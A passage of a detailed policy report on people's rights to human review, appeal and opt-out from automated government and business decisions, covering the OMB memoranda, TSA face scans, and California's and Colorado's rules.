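The argument supports having a human make the initial decision, because under an appeal the software would already have judged the case. But it was made for jury trials and is meant to apply only to "certain spheres" of decision. An accusation of benefit fraud is enough like a criminal charge for the reasoning to apply, but an ordinary credit check is much less like one. A wealthy loan officer may never need a small loan, and nobody thinks this disqualifies her from deciding on one.

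### Someone who can answer for the decision

A caseworker who ends a family's food assistance can be asked why, and her employer can discipline her if she has no good answer. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't be held responsible for the decision. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) presents a demanding version of this argument, in which accountability requires a person to take part in making the decision, not just supervise from a distance or review the results afterwards. The argument would hold even if software produced better results.

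*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues that the people who wrote the software's rules have not decided a case that they did not foresee. It is responding to the objection that writing the rules makes them responsible for what the software does. The argument therefore applies to decisions that existing rules cannot settle, such as whether unusual circumstances excuse a late application. It applies much less to checking whether someone's income is above a fixed limit.

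Huq objects that officials often act without giving reasons. Police stop people on the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, without explaining why, while an algorithm at least has reasons built into its design. But those reasons explain why the agency adopted a rule, and the woman who has lost her benefits wants to know why it applies to her.

A more serious difficulty is that a person can sign a decision without really making it. Under the Nevada plan that AUSPUBLAW discusses, the tool would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The referee would be signing the tool's analysis, and disagreeing would take more work than agreeing. If accountability is the reason for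 a prior human decision, the law has to give the referee enough time and freedom to reach their own view.

Institutions can also answer for mistakes when individuals do not. Michigan paid to settle one suit over its fraud findings, while two supervisors at the state agency won immunity in another. Someone who mainly wants compensation may benefit more from a right to sue the agency than from having a named official responsible for the decision.

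### Contesting decisions as a check on power

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) focuses on what happens after a decision has been made. American proposals for regulating AI had mostly relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban support these measures but argue that people also need an individual right to contest decisions. This right would adapt due process to automated decisions and could cover private companies.

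A right to contest decisions can vary in two ways. The law may set precise rules, such as a deadline for replying, or a broad standard that leaves the details open. It may also provide only a procedure, or give people substantive rights to rely on as well. Examples include the GDPR, the American system for removing copyrighted material from websites, and the federal law on disputed credit card charges. Contesting decisions is thus already routine in some private businesses, on a very large scale.

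This argument holds whether or not software is worse than people. Even an accurate system has power over the people it judges, and they have no way to resist a wrong decision if only the deployer can say whether it was right. They need someone who is independent of the first decision and has authority to change it to reconsider their case. The argument supports an appeal with human review, though in principle a separate and independent automated system could do part of the review.

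Huq sympathizes with the worry about power but doubts that individual rights do much about it. He notes that defendants have had extensive procedural rights for half a century, and the state has found other ways to get what it wants. The people who use such rights may also be those who need them least. Levesque (2024) coined the term "analog privilege" for elites getting human attention while software handles everyone else, with examples from legal services and online content moderation. If only confident and well-advised people appeal, a right meant to check power may mostly benefit those who already have some. That is a reason to make appeals easy, or to add a prior human decision that nobody has to request.

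Adam-Prassl (2026) makes the most recent criticism, though he shares the aim of protecting people from automated decisions. *The Right to a Human Decision* examines the motives behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl would instead protect human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop", so that they help frame automated decisions and can contest them. His position is much closer to Kaminski and Urban's than to Huq's, because it gives up the general right to a human decider but keeps the right to challenge the result.

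The case for human fallback when an automated system breaks down doesn't depend on any of these theories. Someone whose face the agency's website cannot match to her license gets no decision. Even if Huq is right about everything else, a well-calibrated machine decision cannot help her until a person lets her into the system.

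## What have federal agencies had to offer since 2024?

The White House could not make private lenders or employers follow the Blueprint without new legislation, but it could give orders to federal agencies. It did so on March 28, 2024, through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and programs. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum that officials usually call M-24-10. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. After that date, they had to stop using any system that fell short, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

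For four months, an OMB memorandum required agencies to offer people an opt-out, with large exceptions. OMB then replaced it with a memorandum that kept human review but dropped the general opt-out.

### What M-24-10 required

The relevant duties applied to rights-impacting AI, which OMB defined as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision or action also had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights or privacy, on equal opportunities in areas such as housing and work, or on access to critical government services. OMB listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including deciding who qualifies for benefits, flagging suspected benefit fraud and screening job applicants. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could rule that a listed use did not meet the definition, but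 only after a documented risk assessment.

If using such a system led to a refusal of benefits or another adverse decision, the agency had to notify the person affected. The notice had to include a clear way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal.

If the person contested the decision, the agency had to give them "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate". It could use an existing appeal process for this. The duty applied only "where practicable and consistent with applicable law and governmentwide guidance", but an agency that could not offer an appeal still had to arrange some other human oversight of the AI.

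The opt-out carried the same qualifier. Where it applied, agencies had to offer a convenient way to choose a human alternative and make it prominent and accessible. Young called this especially critical where people reasonably expected an alternative, or where the lack of one would limit access to a service or cause unwarranted harm. Those tests come almost directly from the Blueprint.

Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. People who commit fraud would have the most reason to opt out. The exception would also cover a system like Michigan's, which seriously harmed people who had committed no fraud. But those people needed a notice they would see and a person who would listen, and M-24-10 did not exempt fraud systems from either requirement.

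A chief AI officer could also waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to essential agency work. The officer could also waive the opt-out by demonstrating that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because caseworkers treated one racial group worse than the software did, or that offering it would impose "undue hardship on the agency".

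These grounds were broad, and OMB did not define an unacceptable impediment or undue hardship. The official who applied the terms was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The main restraint was disclosure, since the official had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and the agency had to publish a summary with its reasons unless law or government policy prevented publication.

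M-24-10 would not have helped the woman who lost her food assistance over a mistyped digit, because it covered federal agencies' own use of AI and her benefit came through a state agency. OMB encouraged federal agencies to consider its practices when setting conditions for grants, but did not require it. The memorandum's definition of AI also excluded software that only follows human-written rules, so it probably would not cover a program that compares two sets of wage records, or one that applies if-then rules as Michigan's did. The memorandum created no rights for the public, so a person could not sue under it if an agency refused them an opt-out.

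### How the duties weakened before they took effect

The draft that OMB published for comment in November 2023 was stricter in several ways. It covered AI that served as "a basis" for a decision, not only a "principal" one. It had no fraud exception to the opt-out and no hardship waiver, and it stated that an opt-out "must exist" where people reasonably expected an alternative. It required human consideration of contested decisions without the qualifier "where practicable". Its deadline was August 1, 2024, four months before the final one.

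Other changes made the requirements stricter. The draft required agencies to notify people only "where practicable", but the final version dropped those words. It also limited extensions to one year and added the duty to publish waivers.

Adding the word "principal" has probably mattered most. It raises the same difficulty as "solely" in European law, because an agency can say that the software informed an official, who then decided. A court settled the question in the SCHUFA case, but American agencies apply the test to themselves.

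Few systems fully complied by the deadline. Agencies had identified 227 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and 206 of these received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work to reduce new risks, so the extensions are not evidence that agencies were resisting opt-outs in particular.

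*AI in Action*, by federal chief information officer Clare Martorana (2025), gives the only governmentwide figure on human alternatives from this period. It reports that nearly half of rights-impacting uses had an established way to appeal, to opt out, or both. More than half had neither, though some of those may have qualified for an exception or an extension. Because the figure combines appeals and opt-outs, it does not show how many systems people could opt out of.

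### What M-25-21 kept

President Trump took office in January 2025 and ordered a new federal approach to AI within days. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), numbered M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on April 3. It tells agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI but keeps many of the safeguards in M-24-10.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
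|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI, which merges the two |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not make without additional human involvement | Agencies ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Human review of contested decisions | Required "where practicable" | Required "when appropriate" |
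| Opt-out | Required "where practicable", with exceptions | Only for pilot programs, "when possible" |
| Ruling that a listed use is not covered | Chief AI officer decides after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official" decides and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The appeal clause survived more fully than the other earlier provisions. Under M-25-21, when AI contributes to a decision that harms someone, the agency must offer that person "a timely human review" and an opportunity to appeal. This is clearer than the earlier reference to consideration and potential remedy, although "when appropriate" leaves agencies about as much discretion as "where practicable" did. Agencies may still adapt an existing appeal process, but M-25-21 omits the instruction to arrange other human oversight where no appeal is possible.

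Dropping individual notice makes the appeal less useful. Other laws often require an agency to tell people that it has refused or ended a benefit, and *Goldberg* requires notice of the reasons before an agency ends welfare payments. But someone who does not know that software shaped the decision may not think to question a face match or a risk score.

The clause on human oversight is also vaguer. Agencies previously had to identify the decisions AI could not make alone, which could have led to a rule that a person must decide first. They now have to provide oversight suited to the use, and a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

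The only remaining opt-out applies to pilot programs. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, and people should be able to opt into and out of them when possible. A member of the public may therefore be able to avoid a system during its pilot but lose that choice once the agency adopts it. Agencies can still waive the other practices on the same two general grounds as before. The separate grounds for waiving the opt-out requirement disappeared because the requirement itself was removed.

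M-25-21 also narrowed the list of presumed uses. In 2024, OMB presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. Under the newer memorandum, the presumption applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can therefore argue that a fraud detector falls outside the list because an investigator reads its alerts.

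### What agencies have done since

Agencies first had to publish plans for following the memorandum. Most adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI and put their chief AI officers in charge of tracking such systems, but FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, found that some agencies' steps for classifying a system were more complex than others'. The National Archives would allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. For hiring software that OMB presumes to be high-impact, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that agencies can adopt the practices, seek a waiver, or document why the system does not fit the definition.

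The next evidence comes from inventories, in which agencies list their AI systems every year. OMB's combined file for 2025 contains about 3,600 uses, of which agencies labeled 445 high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallied what agencies reported about appeals for those 445:

| Appeal process | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 16 |
| In progress | 78 |
| Not applicable | 34 |
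| Not stated | 317 |

An appeal may exist even where an agency left the answer blank. The file also includes systems that agencies had not yet deployed or had retired, and agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline. The departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice account for 329 of the 445 uses, so gaps in their entries could explain most of the blanks. But even among the 128 uses with an answer, only one in eight had an established appeal.

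Agencies' reported compliance after April 3 was better but uneven. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said its one high-impact use complied. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, neither answered the reporters nor posted updates.

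Agencies have so far made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department waived independent review of the tool, although it had classified it as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that waivers could become more common and said their use would be a sign of how well the safeguards were working.

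More often, agencies avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by reclassifying a system. Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact are not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who found that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, one of the officials who announced the Blueprint, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine.

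In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The second group included a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information from records to help officers find people for deportation. The department reasoned that the tool produces only standardized address data. An officer may make the final decision to visit an address, but a visit to the wrong address would still affect the person there.

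Even the high-impact label did not guarantee an appeal. In May 2025, immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets them photograph someone and compare the face with government records. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement still reported no established appeal process and no appropriate fail-safe. An appeal would in any case be a weak protection for someone detained on the spot because of a false match. That person needs an agent who will look at other evidence of identity before acting.

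Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries. But it had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explanation and deleted the tool's listed safeguards. It also moved a license-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices do not apply. It upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact, then marked an appeal as not applicable. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

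Agencies report all of this themselves. An audit by Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had no standard process for verifying that its AI complied with federal guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The department had documented thirteen uses at least a year late. The safeguard entries also record only whether an appeal process exists, not the figures on requests and waiting times that the Blueprint recommended.

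### Face recognition at airports

Airport security is an unusually good test of an opt-out because the human alternative is already at the checkpoint. At Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints, a camera photographs the traveler and software compares the picture with the one on their identification. Travelers who decline can have an officer compare their face with the ID photo instead, as officers did before TSA introduced the cameras. They can make this choice without knowing how accurate the software is.

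The promise predates M-24-10. A 2023 Homeland Security directive gave U.S. citizens a right to opt out of face recognition for specific uses outside law enforcement, according to TheBlaze's *DHS reveals AI policies to prevent unintended bias with use of face*. TSA also describes its checkpoint face scans as voluntary. The scans had reached more than 250 airports by May 2025, according to *Comply To Fly?*, a report by Buolamwini, Raman and Dean for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI.

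The Algorithmic Justice League surveyed travelers about their experiences with the TSA's facial recognition, collecting 420 scorecards from 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*. Of the travelers who responded, 99% said no officer had told them they could opt out, and nearly three in four said they had received no notice of the scans. Among those who opted out, 67% reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what they perceived as extra scrutiny.

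These travelers were not a random sample. People who dislike face recognition, or who had an unpleasant encounter, were more likely to fill in a scorecard for a group that campaigns on the issue, so 67% is probably too high for travelers in general. The finding about spoken notice is harder to dismiss, because nearly all the travelers gave the same answer and a federal watchdog found a similar problem.

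That watchdog was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), whose staff published a report on the program in May 2025. The staff acknowledged that a program that changes often is difficult to run, but said that travelers must know they can opt out and have a real opportunity to do so. One TSA agent had wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause a delay, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. The staff wanted the scans to remain voluntary. They considered recommending that TSA ask travelers for affirmative consent, but left this out along with further proposals on signs and notice (PCLOB, 2025). They said the program was too new to have produced a detailed record of its effects.

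Asking for consent would make a human check the default for travelers who aren't told they have a choice, instead of the face scan they get now. When few people know they can choose, most get the default.

The legal basis for the opt-out is also weak. The board's staff could not establish whether the 2023 directive was still in force and recommended that the department say whether it was, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary, Improve Transparency* (2025). M-24-10, which might have supported an opt-out, was no longer in force by then. A bill in Congress would let TSA use face recognition to confirm identity only if it told travelers that the photograph was voluntary and did not treat those who declined worse, according to Papers, Please! (2025). Lawmakers had tried since 2023 to pause the program but had not succeeded by the end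 of August 2026, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026). The opt-out therefore rests mainly on TSA's own policy, which the agency could change.

Travelers could still decline TSA face scans in late November 2026, and Miller (2026) wrote in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that those who did would almost certainly face no major repercussions. Data security had become another reason to consider declining. In October, Cope and Ladun (2026) reported in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* that Homeland Security's inspector general had found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data, although the details are classified.

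TSA is introducing automated biometric gates, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026). Opting out is little trouble while an officer is standing at every lane. If gates replace some of those officers, travelers who decline may have to wait longer for a person, even if the opt-out policy stays the same.

### Identity checks at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service announced a similar arrangement in February 2022. It had planned to make taxpayers use face recognition from a private company, ID.me, to open online accounts. After members of Congress and privacy groups objected, it said people could instead prove their identity in a live video interview, without providing biometric data. The interview is both an opt-out and a fallback, since someone whose face the software cannot match can also ask for it. It does not help a person without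 a camera or a reliable internet connection.

M-24-10 would not necessarily have required such an alternative, because an agency could describe an identity check as fraud prevention. Young acknowledged this overlap in a footnote and left in place any other federal guidance that required an opt-out from biometric identity checks.

### Reaching a person at a company

Neither memorandum gives people a right to reach a human when they call a government agency. Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses include a voice bot for its call centers (Government Executive, 2026), but M-25-21 does not specifically require such a bot to transfer a caller who asks for an operator.

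Federal officials have tried to create that right for customers of private companies. In August 2024, the Biden administration announced a campaign against practices that waste consumers' time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned a rule that would let customers of banks and other financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button. In October, the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into similar requirements for telephone, cable and internet companies. An inquiry only gathers comments, and the bureau had not proposed its rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

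The idea has support in both parties. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. Their bill would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask.

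## Where can people opt out under state law, and how does California's rule work?

Congress has not given people a general right to refuse a private company's automated decisions, so they must rely on state law. Most states with a general consumer privacy law let residents opt out of "profiling", meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's finances, health or reliability. The opt-out usually covers only profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, a limit much like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

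Virginia's law, in force since 2023, goes no further. Delaware and New Hampshire limit the right to "solely automated" decisions, and Texas does much the same by defining profiling as solely automated processing. In these states a company can avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve what the software recommends, unless a court follows European regulators and still treats the decision as solely automated when the employee merely passes on the software's answer. Connecticut used the same wording until July 2026, when an amendment extended its opt-out to any automated decision with significant effects.

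Even without the word "solely", these opt-outs have limited reach. The laws typically count decisions about jobs and loans as significant, but outside California they generally do not protect people as employees or job applicants, and many exempt banks that already follow federal privacy law. The laws also do not bind state agencies, so the woman who lost her food assistance could not use an opt-out. The opt-outs let people stop a kind of data processing, but they generally do not promise that a person will decide instead.

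### Colorado's three tiers and Minnesota's right to question a result

Colorado's privacy rules sort automated processing into three tiers to account for employees who approve every result. Processing is "solely automated" if no person reviews it, and "human reviewed" if a person looks at the result but does not consider it meaningfully. It is "human involved" under the Colorado Attorney General's *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-2.02* if someone gives "meaningful consideration" to the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome.

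People can opt out of profiling in the solely automated and human reviewed tiers. A business may refuse an opt-out if its processing is human involved, but it must then explain in plain language how the profiling works and what role the human involved plays. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* also require a business in any of the three tiers to assess profiling that carries certain foreseeable risks, such as unfair treatment.

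Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, adds a right that applies after the decision. If a business profiles someone for a significant decision, that person can question the result, learn the reason for it, and review the data used. Where feasible, the business must also tell them what they could have done to get a different result. If the data were wrong, they can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

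This suits a mistake like the mistyped digit much better than an opt-out does, but it falls short of a right to human review. A business could correct the digit and run the same software again, which would be enough for a factual error but not for someone with unusual circumstances to explain. Connecticut's 2026 amendment added a weaker version that provides for re-evaluation only in housing decisions.

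### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must let candidates request "an alternative selection process or accommodation".

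Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the city's implementing rules do not require employers to provide one. Disabled candidates can still be entitled to an accommodation under other laws.

The law also covers fewer tools than it appears to. Under the city's rules, an employer that uses a score alongside other criteria is covered only if it gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses the score to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors therefore does not have to notify candidates.

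### Which businesses and decisions California covers

California's rule goes further than any of these because it requires some businesses to offer an alternative. In 2020 the state's voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and directed it to write rules on opting out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they are now part of CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Businesses must comply with the ADMT provisions from January 1, 2027.

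California's rules cover only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough: annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information about at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The law doesn't cover government agencies or many nonprofits. Unlike other states' privacy laws, it protects employees and job applicants.

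A "significant decision" is one that provides or denies any of the following:

- financial or lending services;
- housing;
- education, including admission, diplomas, suspension and expulsion;
- work or pay, including hiring, promotion, firing, bonuses and the assignment of tasks;
- health care.

The list does not include insurance or public benefits, and the rule expressly excludes advertising. The privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many loan applications will fall outside the rule even though lending is on the list. Colorado's 2026 act, which takes effect on the same day, covers insurance and public benefits and has no size threshold.

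### When software replaces a human decision

California defines ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or to "substantially replace" it. Software substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's participation to count as human involvement, the person must:

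1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyze the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clerk who forwards refusals without reading the files fails the second condition. An analyst who reads every file but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score probably fails the third. California requires the reviewer to consider other relevant information as well as the output, although the agency has said that this does not mean all relevant information. Colorado's privacy rules are less demanding because a person may consider either the data or the output.

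The type of technology makes little difference. Even a spreadsheet can qualify if it replaces human decision-making. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a business that uses a spreadsheet to identify traits its best managers share, then promotes the junior employees who have them.

Many hiring systems combine automated and human decisions. Suppose an employer's software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the other 100 applications. The software has decided about the 900 without human involvement. Some commenters wanted the CPPA to exempt software that recruiters use to search applications for particular terms. The agency refused, according to *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments on the revised rules, because an employer could use such a search to make a hiring decision without human involvement.

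### Notice and the opt-out

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must name the specific decision, since "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must explain how people can opt out and how they can later request an explanation of what the software did. It must also describe the kinds of information that affect the output, how the business uses that output, and how it would make the decision for someone who opts out. The business can leave out trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud.

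Opting out should take little effort. The business must provide at least two ways to do it, including a link in the notice if it deals with people online. It can't make people create an account or go through formal identity verification. It must let them confirm that it has processed the request, must not retaliate, and must generally wait 12 months before asking them to reconsider. California's rule has no exception for fraud detection, unlike the opt-out in the 2024 federal memorandum.

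If someone opts out before the processing begins, the business must not start it. If they opt out later, the business has up to 15 business days to stop, but the rule does not require it to reopen a decision the software has already made.

The rule is less specific about what people get when they opt out. Since ADMT is technology that replaces human decision-making, the alternative will normally have to be a decision by a person who meets the three conditions above. The rule sets no time limit for that decision. It also leaves unclear whether the person may look at the same software's score, and some people who opt out would not want that score used.

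### The appeal that can replace the opt-out

A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose to offer appeals, because anyone might opt out but mostly people who have been refused will appeal.

The reviewer must understand the software's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. These conditions closely match the test for human involvement. The reviewer must also consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal. The business must explain how to appeal and make it easy. It has 10 business days to acknowledge an appeal and 45 calendar days to answer it, or 90 if it gives a reason for the delay.

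Unlike *Goldberg*, California's rule applies to private companies. It doesn't guarantee the oral hearing or the pause in the decision's effects that *Goldberg* requires, and the reviewer may be an employee of the business.

Under two further exceptions, a business need not offer either an opt-out or an appeal. The first covers hiring and admissions, if the business uses the software solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or in an educational program. The second covers software the business uses solely to assign work or set pay. In both cases, the software must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. The business initially decides for itself whether the software meets these conditions, but it must also carry out a risk assessment, by the end of 2027 for systems already in use.

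These exceptions don't cover promotion, demotion, suspension or firing, so a covered company that uses software to fire workers, as in the Blueprint's example, must offer them either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer.

### One applicant, two procedures

Suppose a man applies to rent an apartment from a company large enough to be covered. Its software checks applications against the company's own records of past tenants. It confuses him with a man of the same name who moved out owing rent, and gives him a low score.

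In one version of the story, a trained leasing agent makes the decision. She knows what the score means, reads it alongside his application, and is free to approve him. She may notice that the two men have different birth dates and give him the apartment. But even if she misses this and refuses him, the company has met the test for human involvement, so the software is not ADMT. The company does not have to tell him about the software, offer him an opt-out or hear an appeal. If he found out about the mistake, he could use a separate right to make the company correct its records, but it would not have to reconsider his application.

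In the other version, the software sends the refusal without anyone looking at the file. In that case, the company had to give him a notice when he applied. If it offered an opt-out, he could have asked for a person then, but like most people he had no reason to expect a mix-up. Opting out after the refusal will not get him this apartment.

If the company offers an appeal instead, he can write that he has never rented from it, and the reviewer must consider this. But he may not know what to write, because the rule does not require the company to give reasons when it refuses him. He can request an explanation, but the company has the same 45 to 90 days to provide one. If he waits for it before appealing, the whole process could take 180 days. The rule does not require the company to keep the apartment vacant in the meantime.

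He would have fewer rights if the same company had rejected him for a job. As long as the software assessed only his ability to do the work and met the other conditions, the company could reject him without human involvement and would not have to offer him an opt-out or an appeal. It would still have to name the exception in its notice and explain the decision if he asked.

### What the agency narrowed

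The 2024 drafts covered many more systems. CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) included software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, such as by producing a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The leasing agent's decision would have been covered if she had relied mainly on the score. The agency dropped this wording in May 2025.

| | 2024 drafts | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
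| Role of the software | Replaces a human decision or is a key factor in one | Replaces a human decision |
| Significant decisions | Also included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and health care |
| Other uses that triggered the ADMT duties | Extensive profiling, and training certain systems | None |
| Exceptions for hiring and assigning work | Business had to evaluate the software and adopt safeguards | Software must work and must not unlawfully discriminate |

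Some of the profiling and training that the CPPA removed from the ADMT provisions still requires a risk assessment, but the agency weakened those assessments too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

The main change the agency adopted was close to what businesses had pressed for. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the opt-out should apply only to decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency's board not to overregulate AI, according to StateScoop. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that the agency said it wanted to simplify the rules and reduce costs for businesses.

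### Can a business leave the rule by adding a reviewer?

Critics told the agency that the final definition would let companies avoid the rule by adding minimal human involvement. Some said businesses had used the same strategy to get around New York City's hiring law. Others cited automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority.

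The agency replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because claiming human involvement that does not meet the test would break the law. It added that analyzing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources.

California's test depends on what reviewers know, do and have authority to change. It deals well with token reviewers, since an employee who approves hundreds of refusals an hour is not analyzing them. It deals less well with automation bias, because a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time can still trust a score too much. In the SCHUFA case, the European court asked how strongly the lender relied on the score, but a company could probably satisfy California's test even if its reviewers almost always agreed with the software.

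Applicants can benefit when a business leaves the rule this way and does it properly, because everyone then gets a human decision from the start, including people who would never have appealed. An article for employers in the National Law Review noted that enough human involvement takes a tool outside the rule, and some employers may respond by training real reviewers. But applicants then lose the notice, the explanation and the chance to contest a mistake. Colorado's privacy rules avoid part of this loss by requiring a business that refuses an opt-out to explain what its human reviewer does.

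It will also be hard to tell which businesses have real reviewers. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the privacy law over violations of the ADMT rules, so enforcement falls to the agency and the state attorney general. People can send the agency a sworn complaint, but someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know that software was involved. The agency may therefore have to rely heavily on its power to audit businesses.

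## How did Colorado's right to appeal become a right to human review?

California's ADMT rule stops applying once a qualified person makes the decision. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, expected people and software to decide many cases together, and wanted anyone they refused to be able to ask for reconsideration. The state's first law on the subject provided for this through an appeal, and the law that replaces it on January 1, 2027 provides for "meaningful human review" instead.

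### The appeal of 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. If such a system contributed to a decision against someone, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal. The appeal had to allow human review "if technically feasible". The deployer did not have to offer an appeal if it would be against the person's interest, for instance because a delay could endanger their life.

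Read literally, the condition about feasibility excused very few companies. An employee can read a loan file without any special technology, so human review of a loan is technically feasible even when it costs more than the loan would earn. But the act did not describe what the reviewer had to do. A company might have complied by having someone open the file, see the software's refusal and confirm it.

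In 2025 lawmakers considered exempting time-limited or competitive decisions from the right to appeal, which works badly for some of them. If an employer fills a job, a rejected applicant who wins an appeal three weeks later cannot have the job, and holding it open until every appeal ends would make the successful applicant wait. But the exemption could have covered most hiring, many college places and any apartment with two applicants, which are a large share of the decisions the act was meant for. Lawmakers did not adopt it, and at a special session that August they postponed the whole act from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

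### Repeal and replacement

The act never took effect. A state work group proposed a narrower framework under which people could request "a meaningful human review or reconsideration", according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace*. Lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9. Polis signed it on May 14.

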